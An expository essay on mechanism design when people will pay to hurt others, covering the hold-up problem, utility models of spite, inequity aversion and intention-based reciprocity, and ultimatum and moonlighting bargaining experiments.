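# Negative reciprocity in mechanism design: what rules can achieve when people will pay to hurt each other

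## Mechanisms, implementation and the assumption of selfish players

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. Eric Maskin called it the "engineering" side of economic theory in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007). The rules may govern an auction, a vote, a tax or a private contract. The designer usually lacks information that the participants have, such as what the bidders would pay or whether a supplier did good work, so the rules have to get it from people who may gain by hiding it. Most of the theory assumes that these people care only about their own payoffs.

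Negative reciprocity is a wish to lower another person's payoff because that person has acted unkindly or seems about to. People who feel it will give up money to hurt that person. Rules that work well among selfish people can fail among people who feel this way, and occasionally an arrangement that selfish people would wreck works because someone is ready to take revenge.

### A good whose worth no court can check

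A seller makes a good for one particular buyer. Careless work costs her 30 and makes the good worth 120 to him, while careful work costs her 120 and makes it worth 260. The two have 140 to share if she works carefully and 90 if she doesn't, so both could gain from a deal in which she takes care. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) uses these numbers in a laboratory experiment.

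Both parties can observe how much the good turned out to be worth, but a judge cannot. Economists call such information observable but unverifiable. It makes the obvious contract, which would set a price of 190 for a good worth 260 and 85 for a good worth 120, unenforceable. Once the good exists, the buyer has an incentive to claim that it is worth 120, even if it is worth 260, and the judge has no way to tell whether the buyer or the seller is right. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, formalize this restriction by assuming that the messages available to the players cannot vary with the true value and that the outcome depends only on the messages. A contract can therefore base the price only on what the players say the good is worth.

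Without an enforceable price, the parties bargain after the seller has put in her effort. Suppose the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He only has to match what she could get for the good elsewhere, which is the same whether or not she took care. She foresees this and works carelessly. This is the hold-up problem, in which a person who must invest before the price is guaranteed cannot make the other side pay for the investment, and so invests too little.

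Fehr and colleagues recount that economists have used unverifiable information to explain where one firm should end and another begin, which services a government should run itself, and how lenders and entrepreneurs divide control. If a well-designed contract could make that information verifiable, these explanations would lose their basis.

### Rules, outcomes and predictions

A player's material payoff is what he or she receives in money or goods, leaving aside any feelings about others. The buyer's payoff is the value of the good, if he gets it, minus what he pays. The seller's payoff is what she receives minus the cost of her effort. The buyer may pay more than the seller receives, because a third party may keep some of the money. Fines are represented this way.

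A social choice function specifies the outcome the designer wants in each possible state of the world. In the example, the designer wants trade at 190 when the good is worth 260 and at 85 when it is worth 120. If those prices held, the seller would earn 70 from careful work and 55 from careless work, so she would take care, and the buyer would also end with 70.

A mechanism consists of the messages or actions open to each participant and the rule that turns them into an outcome and payments. Here is a simple one. Buyer and seller each write "high" or "low" on a slip of paper without seeing the other's slip. If the slips match, they trade at the corresponding price. If the slips differ, there is no trade and an arbitrator destroys the good. When the good is in fact worth 260, the material payoffs are these:

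| | Seller writes "high" | Seller writes "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer writes "high"** | buyer 70, seller 70 | buyer 0, seller −120 |
| **Buyer writes "low"** | buyer 0, seller −120 | buyer 175, seller −35 |

To predict what people will do under such rules, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own. Two truthful slips are a Nash equilibrium, because switching alone to "low" would cut the buyer's payoff from 70 to 0 and the seller's from 70 to −120. Truthful slips are also an equilibrium for the careless good, with payoffs of 35 for the buyer and 55 for the seller. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting the truth is an equilibrium.

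The careful good has a second equilibrium, in which both write "low". The buyer then gains 175 and the seller loses 35, but she would lose 120 if she alone told the truth. The slips therefore achieve only partial implementation, meaning that at least one equilibrium gives the wanted outcome, while full implementation requires that every equilibrium does. The buyer would like to steer play towards the bad equilibrium, and the designer has no good way of punishing him for it. Maskin identifies the underlying problem, which is that it may be hard to determine which of two players deviated. The deviator is easier to spot among three or more.

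A mechanism also has to attract participants. It is individually rational if nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. Without an arbitrator, a selfish seller in the experiment would do careless work and a selfish buyer would pay the lowest price allowed, 70, leaving the buyer with 50 and the seller with 40. Truthful reporting would give each of them 70, so both should want to take part.

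The two requirements can conflict when each side knows only its own valuation, as is usual in auctions and in most sales between strangers. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by overstating her valuation and Peter by understating his. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter values the piano at least a quarter of a unit more than Erika does, so they miss every smaller gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule could capture all the gains while keeping participation voluntary. In this setting, a rule is incentive compatible if, whatever a player's true valuation,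 reporting it brings at least as high an expected payoff as any other report, given the likely valuations of the other side.

### Moving in turn

When players act one after another, Nash equilibrium allows threats that nobody would carry out. *Hold-Up* (Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, 2013) gives the example of an artist who agrees to paint a client's portrait for $5,000. The work takes $2,000 worth of her time, and the picture is worth $8,000 to him and nothing to any other buyer. When she has finished, he calls it rather ugly and offers $1,000. No court will rule on beauty, so she can only accept or refuse.

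Suppose she had warned him that she would burn the picture rather than take less than the agreed price. If he believes her, he pays the $5,000 and she never has to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither of them could do better by changing plans alone. But an artist who cares only about money would accept a real offer of $1,000 rather than burn the picture. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes her threat by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. We can find it by working backwards from the end. She would accept $1,000, so he will offer $1,000. She would therefore lose $1,000 by painting the portrait, so she turns the commission down.

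This stricter prediction gives designers more power because it rules out bad equilibria that rest on empty threats. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that in most economic settings a mechanism with at most three stages can implement almost any choice rule, under reasonable conditions even with two players. Maskin and Jean Tirole later applied the idea to hold-up. In their scheme, the buyer reports a value, the seller may challenge the report, and fines make lying and false challenges unprofitable. Selfish players therefore tell the truth in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In theory, this solves the problem of unverifiable information. Yet firms do not seem to write such contracts, and Maskin asked in 2002 why "the market for institutions has not stepped into the breach". Fehr and colleagues attribute the absence of these contracts to retaliation.

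### Where selfishness enters the design

In checking that truthful slips were an equilibrium, the designer compared the buyer's 70 with the buyer's 0 and stopped there. The seller's payoffs never came into it. But a buyer who switches to "low" against a truthful seller costs himself 70 and costs her 190. Suppose he minds her gains, so that he subtracts 0.4 of her payoff from his own. His side of the table becomes:

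| | Seller writes "high" | Seller writes "low" |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer writes "high"** | 70 − 28 = 42 | 0 + 48 = 48 |
| **Buyer writes "low"** | 0 + 48 = 48 | 175 + 14 = 189 |

Against a truthful seller, the selfish buyer got 70 from honesty and 0 from lying. Now the buyer gets 42 from honesty and 48 from lying, and lying is also better against a lying seller. The ranking flips once the fraction passes 70/190, or about 0.37. A seller who expects this also writes "low", because losing 35 is better than losing 120. If she expects it early enough, she makes the careless good instead and earns 55. No one destroys anything and the trade looks peaceful to an outsider, but the buyer's attitude prevents the 50 of surplus that careful work would have added.

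A threshold of 0.37 is a fairly comfortable margin. Many textbook mechanisms have no margin at all, because a designer who wants to raise the most revenue or pay the least subsidy reduces the reward for honesty until the player is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, give an example of a trade in which the buyer earns as much by always claiming a low valuation as by telling the truth, but the false claim lowers the seller's payoff. Even a slight grudge against the seller would therefore give the buyer a reason to lie that a selfish buyer doesn't have.

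Selfishness is a separate assumption in sequential games too. Subgame perfection requires only that players choose what they like best. The prediction that the artist takes the $1,000 also assumes that she likes money and is indifferent to the client's fate. If the low offer would make her angry enough to burn the portrait, and the client knows it, he pays the $5,000, so she accepts the commission. Her willingness to take revenge solves the hold-up problem. Dufwenberg and colleagues compare her with a tutor who faces the same costs and prices, and whose student makes the same low offer after the lessons. The tutor cannot take back the knowledge, so her anger does not deter him and the hold-up problem returns.

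### Three reasons to hurt someone

Subtracting 0.4 of the seller's payoff says nothing about why the buyer minds her gains, and the reason matters for what he will do.

Spite is a wish to lower another person's payoff regardless of how that person has behaved. For example, a driver about to leave a parking space notices a stranger waiting for it and stays a minute longer, wasting his own time as well as hers, though she has done nothing to him. In a model, spite is a fixed negative weight on the other person's payoff, like the 0.4 above.

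Negative reciprocity needs a provocation, actual or expected. The artist who burns the portrait bore the client no ill will when she took the job, and she would gladly have given him the portrait if he had kept to the agreed price.

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, whatever caused them. Suppose two colleagues do the same work, but a quirk in the payroll formula gives one a bonus of $1,000 and the other $100. The second would give up her $100 if that cancelled both bonuses. She is not angry at her colleague, who did not choose the formula, and she would have been content if they had both received $1,000.

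In the slip mechanism these motives lead to different behaviour. A spiteful buyer with a weight of 0.4 lies. A buyer who dislikes inequality tells the truth, since honesty gives 70 to each and lying creates a gap of 120. Fehr and colleagues chose their prices partly so that a liking for equal shares would favour the honest outcome. A reciprocal buyer's choice depends on whether he thinks the seller is treating him badly, and a seller who truthfully writes "high" and asks for an even split is hard to resent. He might well resent the same truthful report if it brought him a heavy fine.

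Negative reciprocity is harder to design for than spite or inequity aversion because it depends on how people have been treated. Spite and inequity aversion depend on final payoffs, so in principle a designer can adjust the payoffs once and proceed as usual. Bierbrauer and Netzer stress that perceived kindness depends on the rules themselves, including options nobody chooses, because people judge an act partly by what the other person could have done instead. Changing a rule to deter a lie may therefore also change how angry an honest challenge makes the liar. Expressing this dependence in a utility function is a separate problem.

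Bierbrauer and Netzer ask how well mechanisms designed for selfish people work when participants care about one another's intentions, and whether such concerns enlarge or shrink the set of outcomes that some mechanism could achieve. Existing mechanisms can fail even if that set does not shrink. A buyer with a grudge ruins the slip mechanism, but other rules might still achieve a price of 190 for careful work, either by leaving him no way to act on his grudge or, as with the portrait, by using somebody's readiness to retaliate.

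## How dislike of another's payoff is written into a utility function

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have 10 units of money to share. The proposer names a division. They divide the money as he proposed if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. Suppose he proposes to keep 8 and give her 2. A responder who cares only about money accepts, because 2 is better than nothing.

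Suppose refusing a proposer's offer costs the responder 2 and costs him 8. The rules then let her destroy his money at a price of 0.25 per unit, and she refuses if she would pay more than that. A utility function for someone who retaliates has to determine this willingness to pay. Some models treat it as a fixed trait, while others make it depend on the gap between the payoffs, on her opinion of the proposer, or on what she thinks he was trying to do.

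### Fixed spite

With a symbol in place of the 0.4 used for the buyer in the slip mechanism, spite becomes:

U₁ = π₁ − ψπ₂

The responder's utility is U₁ = π₁ − ψπ₂, where π₁ is her material payoff, π₂ is the proposer's, and ψ is the most she would pay to destroy one unit of his. If an offer gives her 2 and the proposer 8, her utility is 2 − 8ψ if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses when ψ exceeds 0.25. The buyer with a weight of 0.4 would also refuse.

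### Resenting the other person's happiness

She might mind his enjoyment rather than his money. If he feels the same way about her, each utility depends on the other:

U₁ = π₁ − aU₂ and U₂ = π₂ − bU₁

The weights a and b measure how much each dislikes the other's utility. To remove the circularity, put the expression for U₂ into the equation for U₁:

U₁ = π₁ − a(π₂ − bU₁) = π₁ − aπ₂ + abU₁

Collecting the U₁ terms gives (1 − ab)U₁ = π₁ − aπ₂, and therefore

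U₁ = (π₁ − aπ₂)/(1 − ab)

The denominator arises because each person's happiness affects the other's. An extra unit of money makes her happier by 1, which makes him less happy by b, which in turn makes her happier by ab, and so on. The total effect on her is 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which converges to 1/(1 − ab) only if ab is below 1. With a and b both at 0.5, accepting the offer gives her a utility of (2 − 4)/0.75, or about −2.67, so she refuses.

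If ab equals 1, the equations usually have no solution, and if ab is above 1, their solution makes no sense. For example, if a and b are both 2, she hates his happiness four times as much as before, yet accepting gives her a utility of (2 − 16)/(−3), or about 4.67, so she should accept gladly. An extra unit of money would also lower her utility by a third of a unit. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss the same absurdity between two people who are too fond of each other. They call a system of utilities coherent if every combination of actions leads to exactly one solution and the feedback between utilities does not grow without limit. For larger groups of benevolent people, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, derived well-behaved utilities from the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which, roughly speaking, each person's direct effect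 outweighs the feedback from everyone else. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) do without utility numbers and describe a person by a rule that turns the other's preferences into his or her own.

With two players and ab below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so the proposer's spite towards her doesn't affect her choices. She ranks outcomes by π₁ − aπ₂, which is fixed spite with ψ equal to a, and she refuses when a exceeds 0.25. With a third person, the proposer's spite can matter to her. If she resents the proposer's happiness and he resents his neighbour's, she gains whenever the neighbour does well, because that makes the proposer less happy.

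### Disliking the gap

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of inequity aversion in 1999 and later compared it with its rivals in a survey, Fehr and Schmidt (2020). For two players the utility is

U₁ = π₁ − α·max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β·max(π₁ − π₂, 0)

The first "max" is how far she is behind, or zero if she isn't, and the second is how far she is ahead. The envy weight α measures how much she minds being behind. The weight β, which is never larger than α or 1, measures how much she minds being ahead.

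The offer leaves her 6 behind, so accepting gives her 2 − 6α. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is at least equal, and gives her 0. She refuses when α exceeds 1/3. The threshold is higher than for spite because she resents only the 6 by which he is ahead, while a spiteful responder resents all 8. The two models diverge further as offers improve:

| Offer out of 10 | Spiteful responder refuses if ψ exceeds | Envious responder refuses if α exceeds |
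|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | never refuses |

Unlike spite, inequity aversion can also make a person generous. Someone who could dictate the division would split it equally if her β were above 0.5 and keep everything if it were below. Fehr and Schmidt concede that this prediction is too stark, since many people give away an amount between nothing and half.

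They also assume that people differ in α and β, and the rules determine whose attitudes affect the outcome. If members of a group can punish those who contribute nothing to a shared project, a few envious members may be enough to make selfish ones contribute. But if several proposers compete for one responder, the division can be very unequal even when everyone strongly prefers equality, because no single proposer can prevent the inequality.

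With more than two people, it also matters whom a player compares herself with. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she compares herself with each of the others separately. In a rival model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, she cares about her share of the total. Under that model, someone with too small a share would be just as happy to punish an innocent bystander as the person who took the money, as long as either punishment raised her share equally. Fehr and Schmidt consider this a serious weakness wherever people want to punish a particular offender.

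### When the proposer had no choice

Suppose the rules allow only one division, 8 for him and 2 for her, and he passes it on. The payoffs from accepting and refusing are the same as before, so the thresholds of 0.25 for spite and 1/3 for envy do not change. But Bierbrauer and Netzer cite a study by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher in which people thought an offer of 20 percent very unfair if the proposer could have offered half, less unfair if he had no alternative, and less unfair still if he could only have offered less.

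One explanation is that a deliberate low offer reveals what sort of person he is. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses the utility function

U₁ = π₁ + π₂ · (t₁ + r·t₂)/(1 + r)

The number t₁ is the responder's type, from −1 for the most spiteful to 1 for the most altruistic, and t₂ is the proposer's. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much her attitude toward him depends on his type. If r is 0, his type has no effect, and a negative t₁ represents fixed spite.

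Levine rejected that special case because it could not explain both the offers and the refusals with the same levels of spite. In data from ultimatum games in four countries, refusals of an offer of 3 implied that the middle group of players subtracted 3/7 of the other's payoff from their own. Proposers with that much spite would have demanded 7 for themselves, since their expected utility was 3.71 from demanding 7 and 3.43 from demanding 6. But the middle group demanded 6, which implied less spite than their refusals did.

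Letting attitudes depend on the opponent removes the contradiction. Levine's preferred estimates set r at 0.45 and divide the population into a spiteful fifth with a type of −0.9, a middle half with −0.22, and an altruistic 28 percent with 0.29. A responder from the middle half refuses the offer of 2 if it convinces her that the proposer is spiteful, because her weight on his payoff is then (−0.22 − 0.405)/1.45, or −0.43. If the rules dictated the offer, it tells her nothing about him, so she assumes the population's average type of about −0.21. Her weight is then −0.22, just above the −0.25 at which she would refuse, so she accepts.

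A deliberate low offer can also be uninformative. Levine found that the same estimates permit an equilibrium in which every proposer, kind or nasty, offers 2. Responders learn nothing about the proposer from this offer, and only the spiteful fifth refuse it. Other equilibria fit the actual offers better. Multiple equilibria are also common in ordinary game theory, where actions often signal something that only the actor knows.

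### Judging what someone meant to do

A person of good character can still do something nasty, and the same act can be friendly or hostile depending on what he expected to happen. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, illustrates this with a couple choosing between the opera and a boxing match. She prefers the opera and he prefers the boxing, but both would rather go together than apart. Suppose he goes to the boxing. She has no reason to resent this if she thinks he expects to meet her there. But if she thinks he expects her to be at the opera, she will see him as giving up a pleasant evening to spoil hers, and she may go to the opera to spoil his in return.

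Both situations can be equilibria. He goes to the boxing in both, but she strictly prefers the boxing in one and the opera in the other. No payoffs that depend only on where the two people go can produce both preferences. Her utility therefore has to depend on her beliefs, including her belief about what he believes she will do. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had introduced such games in 1989 and called them psychological games. In these games, beliefs help a player predict what will happen, as they do in ordinary game theory, but they also affect how much she likes the outcome.

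Rabin measures his kindness in two steps. Take the payoffs he could have given her, assuming that she does what he expects. The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest of them, leaving out any outcome that another would improve on for one player without hurting the other. His kindness is what he gives her minus the equitable payoff, divided by the whole range of payoffs he could have given her. Her kindness towards him follows the same rule. Writing k₁ for her kindness and k₂ for his as she perceives it, her utility is

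U₁ = π₁ + k₂(1 + k₁)

If k₂ is negative, she can raise her utility by lowering k₁, in other words by hurting him.

Suppose the proposer can offer the responder either 5 or 2, and he offers 2, expecting her to accept. The equitable payoff is 3.5, so the kindness of his offer is (2 − 3.5)/3, or −0.5. Accepting counts as neutral because she has no other efficient choice, so her k₁ is 0. Refusing leaves him with nothing, so her k₁ is −1. Her utility is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she accepts even though the offer is unkind.

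If they had only 1 to share instead of 10, the same proportions would give her 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 from accepting, and she would refuse. Rabin wanted resentment to matter less when more money is at stake. He expected most people to turn down $0.10 out of $1 and the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million. But his kindness terms have no units, and revenge can add at most 1 to her utility, so she would give up at most one dollar for it if we count in dollars and at most one cent if we count in cents. Fehr and Schmidt object that a change of currency should not change what people do.

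If the proposer had no alternative to offering 2, his kindness is zero by definition, and she accepts however little money is involved.

### Kindness in games played in stages

In games played in turns, Rabin's equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, allows plans that nobody would carry out. For example, a second player may cooperate whether or not the first does. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger corrected this in 2004 with the sequential reciprocity equilibrium, which adds a requirement like subgame perfection. In their model, players also revise their beliefs about each other's intentions as the game unfolds.

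They also measure kindness in money, as the payoff a player gives minus the equitable payoff, without dividing by the range. With two players, the utility is

U₁ = π₁ + Y·k₂·k₁

where Y is her sensitivity to kindness and unkindness. Each unit she takes from him lowers k₁ by 1, so her weight on his payoff is Y·k₂. She refuses the offer when this weight is below −0.25. How she sees an offer of 2 depends on what else he could have done, assuming he expects her to accept whatever he offers:

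| The proposer's alternative | Equitable payoff | Kindness of offering 2 | The responder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | refuses if Y exceeds 1/6 |
| None | 2 | 0 | accepts |
| Offer 0 | 1 | +1 | accepts |

Her response also depends on what he expects her to do. Let Y be 0.15 for both players, and let him choose between offering 5 and 2. If he expects her to accept 2, her weight on his payoff is −0.15 × 1.5, or −0.225, and she accepts, as he expected. If he expects her to accept 5 but refuse 2, then he knowingly leaves her with nothing when he offers 2, though he could have given her 5. The equitable payoff becomes 2.5 and his kindness −2.5. Her weight is now −0.375, so she refuses, and his expectation is again correct.

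In one equilibrium, a proposer who foresees that a low offer will be refused offers 5 to avoid the refusal. In another, he makes the low offer anyway. Suppose he thinks that the responder expects 2 and is determined to refuse it. He sees her as depriving him of the 8 he would get if she accepted, so he wants to hurt her as well. Offering 5 would bring him 5 in money, but being kind to someone so hostile would lower his utility by 0.15 × 8 × 2.5 = 3, leaving 2. Offering 2 brings him no money, but hurting her adds 3 to his utility. He therefore offers 2, knowing she will refuse. Both end up with nothing, and each has judged the other's intentions correctly.

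The same two people can thus end up with 8 and 2, an equal split, or nothing. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger showed that an equilibrium can include an offer the responder is certain to refuse. Fehr and Schmidt complain that some of the equilibria are highly implausible and that the theory has no formal way to exclude them.

### Combining outcomes with intentions

Rabin's responder never refuses an offer that the proposer was obliged to make, however unequal it is, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's responder refuses it as readily as one he chose to make. Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model lies between these two. The responder judges the proposer's kindness by comparing her expected payoff with his, and the comparison has its full effect only if he could have changed the division. If he couldn't, the effect is smaller but not zero.

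Suppose her weight on his payoff falls by 0.1 for each unit she expects to be behind if he had a choice, and by 0.05 if he didn't. An offer of 2 that he expects her to accept puts her 6 behind. Her weight is then −0.6 if the offer was deliberate and −0.3 if it wasn't, so she would like to refuse in either case. But if he were certain she would refuse, both would expect nothing, and she would have no gap to resent. In equilibrium she therefore refuses just often enough to bring her weight to −0.25, which means refusing 58 percent of deliberate offers and 17 percent of involuntary ones. The model can fit more behaviour than its two rivals because it contains versions of both as special cases, though Fehr and Schmidt point out that it is much harder to work with.

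### A weight that varies with expected play

Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel started with general assumptions about preferences instead of a particular theory of fairness. In Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, each player has preferences over his or her own strategies, given what the opponent is doing. These preferences satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, and self-interest decides between strategies that give the opponent the same payoff. It follows that a player acts as if maximizing

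V₁ = u₁ + w·u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' selfish utilities and the weight w may be positive, negative or zero, depending on the opponent's strategy. In Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, the weight depends on how people expect both players to act, which is general enough to include Rabin's formula. A weight of −ψ multiplied by a degree of grievance would also be a version of it.

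The assumptions don't determine the weight w, so whoever applies the model must choose it. For ultimatum games, Segal and Sobel suggest starting with the best payoff that the opponent's strategy leaves open to the player and subtracting a fair payoff. The difference is then divided by the range of payoffs she could get in the whole game and multiplied by a constant c. If the proposer can choose any division and an equal split is fair, an offer of 2 out of 10 gives a weight of c(2 − 5)/10, or −0.3c, and she refuses when c exceeds about 0.83. If 8 and 2 is the only division allowed, the weight depends on which payoff counts as fair. It is zero if 2 is considered fair because nothing better was possible, and she accepts. If the fair payoff is still 5, the weight is c(2 − 5)/2, or −1.5c, and she refuses more readily than before.

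A variable weight can also upset a standard way of checking a mechanism. Segal and Sobel imagine two people making dinner, one bringing the meat and the other the wine. With these payoffs, listed for the cook first, the cook earns more from pheasant whichever wine arrives:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| **Beef** | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| **Pheasant** | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

An action can be a reciprocal player's best response to each of another player's choices but not to a random mix of them, because his weight on the other's payoff depends on how he feels about the choice. Suppose a cook chooses the dish and his friend chooses the wine. If the friend chooses red, the cook is grateful, and he serves beef as a favour if his weight on the friend's payoff is above 0.5. If the friend chooses white, the cook is resentful, and he serves beef to spoil the friend's meal if his weight is below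 −0.1. But if the friend tosses a coin and the cook feels neutral about that, he serves pheasant. When players are selfish, a designer who shows that telling the truth is the best response to each possible report has also shown that it is the best response to any mixture of reports, but this doesn't follow when players are reciprocal.

### What the choice of model means for a designer

A designer can use ordinary game theory with Levine's model, as with fixed spite and inequity aversion, but must also consider what each action reveals about the person who takes it. If players care about each other's intentions, the designer also has to predict what they will expect of each other.

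Full implementation is especially demanding because different expectations can support different equilibria. Rabin proved that no game guarantees that the players part with good feelings towards each other. He also showed that a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, if each player is hurting the other as much as possible, remains an equilibrium once reciprocity enters their utility.

Larger stakes might seem a way out, but the models disagree about whether they help. Here is what happens to the responder's willingness to refuse if the proposer divides 100 instead of 10 and the proportions stay the same:

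| Model | Do unused options matter? | Do beliefs about intentions enter utility? | Effect of multiplying all payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spite | no | no | none |
| Inequity aversion | no | no | none |
| Weight depending on type | only through what a choice reveals | no | none |
| Rabin's kindness | yes | yes | refuses less readily |
| Kindness in stages | yes | yes | refuses more readily |
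| Outcomes and intentions combined | yes | yes | refuses more readily |

In Rabin's model, a designer can make fines and rewards so large that players behave almost as if they were selfish. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, a player resents an unkind act in proportion to the money it costs her, so larger fines also increase her resentment.

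## What bargaining experiments show about retaliation

Spite, envy and resentment would each lead a responder to reject an offer of 2 units out of 10. An experimenter can tell these motives apart by keeping the offer the same and changing who chose it or which other offers were available. Werner Güth ran the first ultimatum experiment with the simpler aim of finding out whether people would still divide a reward fairly in a game of strategy, as they often did when they could divide it as they pleased.

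*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes experiments that Güth published in 1982 with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. Pairs of participants divided between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

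Even a selfish proposer might offer half for fear of ending up with nothing, but selfishness cannot explain the responders' refusals. Güth and Kocher report that in the many experiments since then, proposers have offered 40 to 50 percent on average, and responders have accepted almost all such offers. As offers fall below 20 percent, acceptance rates soon approach zero. A proposer who knew these rates and cared only about money would therefore offer 40 or 50 percent.

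### Other countries and larger sums

Experimenters test how much of an offer is due to fear of refusal by taking away the responder's right to refuse, so that the proposer dictates the division. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that proposers gave less under these rules, so fairness alone could not explain the usual offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis, compares 96 results from ultimatum games in 29 countries with 144 results from games in which the proposer dictates. The gap in offers between the two games depends on where people live. In less developed countries, the analysis did not establish that proposers offer more when the responder can refuse.

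Offers also differ between places. In a 1991 study, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the same game in four countries and found that offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia and lowest in Israel. In small-scale societies, people with more exposure to markets made higher offers. But the same meta-analysis notes that pooled data from 75 ultimatum games had shown no significant differences between continents.

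In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, List, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) found that responders refused the same percentage less often when more money was at stake, and that refusals approached zero as the sums grew. In earlier experiments, which used much smaller sums, raising the stakes had appeared to make little difference. The 2011 design also produced many low offers, so the researchers could observe how people respond to them. Of the utility models described above, only Rabin's predicts this effect of stakes. A designer who measures willingness to pay for revenge in a ten-dollar game may therefore overestimate it for a large contract.

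### Intentions and outcomes

In 1995 Sally Blount compared how people respond to low offers from a proposer, a chance device or a disinterested party. Her results suggested that responders care about who is to blame for a low offer. In *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) praise her for giving the device the same distribution of offers as the human proposers, since people might resent a device that was loaded against them. But they raise two objections. First, participants who faced human proposers had to decide in both roles before learning which one they would play, so they had to put themselves in the proposer's position, while those who faced the device did not. Second, in one treatment Blount led participants to believe that other people had made the offers when the experimenters had made them, and some participants may have noticed.

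The same three economists later ran a set of miniature ultimatum games in which the proposer could always keep 8 and offer 2, but his only alternative varied. In one game it was an equal split, and in another it was to keep all 10. Responders refused the 2 most often when he could have offered half. Inequity aversion alone would have led to the same refusal rate in every game. Dato and Friehe (2024), in *Reciprocity*, describe varying the alternatives as one of two usual ways to isolate intentions, along with letting chance make the first move.

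Falk and colleagues used the moonlighting game, which Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner had devised. Two players start with 12 points each. The first player can take up to 6 points from the second or give her up to 6, and the experimenters triple whatever he gives. She can then transfer points to him or sacrifice up to 6 of her own to destroy three times as many of his.

In 33 pairs the first player chose his own move. In another 23 pairs, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of the second player to determine it. The dice reproduced the frequencies with which people had chosen each move in the earlier experiment, and all second players saw these frequencies. They also had to write down a response to every possible move before they learned the actual one. The results were as follows:

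| | First player chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of his points destroyed after she lost 6 | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| Median number destroyed after she lost 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Second players who punished at least one loss | 55% | 22% |
| Second players who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

After the first player deliberately took 6 points from the second, he had 18 and she had 6. At least a quarter of the second players said they would spend all 6 of their points to destroy all 18 of the first player's.

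Inequity aversion predicts the same behaviour in both columns, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Theories in which only intentions matter predict no rewards or punishments when dice choose, but 39 percent of the second players still rewarded or punished at least one roll. The second player's response to each additional point given or taken was about a quarter as strong with dice as without them, and this weaker response was only marginally significant.

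When dice determine the first player's move, the second player may not feel that she is dealing with him at all. Dato and Friehe therefore let a person make a choice in every case. In their online experiment with 549 participants, the first player chose only the odds of two outcomes. In one, he would have 10 points and the second player 18; in the other, he would have 14 and she would have 10. The kind choice gave the first outcome an 80 percent chance, and the unkind choice gave the second an 80 percent chance. The outcome was then drawn at random, so she could do badly after a kind choice or well after an unkind one.

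Both the first player's intention and the outcome affected the second player's response. For the same outcome, second players' responses gave first players 1.34 points more if the first player had been kind. For the same intention, they gave first players 3.19 points more if the outcome was good for the second player. About 45 percent of second players responded to both intentions and outcomes, 29 percent only to outcomes, 2 percent only to intentions, and 24 percent to neither. Sixty percent of first players made the unkind choice, though on average they earned less than those who made the kind one.

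This result seems to contradict the moonlighting game, where a comparable difference in outcomes changed the response by only 0.09 points when the choice was made by rolling dice. Dato and Friehe suggest that people see little point in correcting bad luck when the other player was a bystander. If so, a bad outcome may anger people mainly when someone helped cause it. In a mechanism, a fine usually follows from another participant's report, which is closer to Dato and Friehe's game than to a roll of the dice. An honest report may therefore cause resentment simply because the person it concerns loses money.

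### Harm compared with help

Theo Offerman reported in 2002 that people are more likely to answer unkindness with harm than kindness with help. Al-Ubaydli and Lee tested this again in *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* (2009), using Falk and Fischbacher's model of outcomes and intentions. To apply the model, they needed to know what a player thought the other player expected her to do. They either asked her directly or told her what the other player had said he expected. Their results largely agreed with Offerman's but depended somewhat on which method they used.

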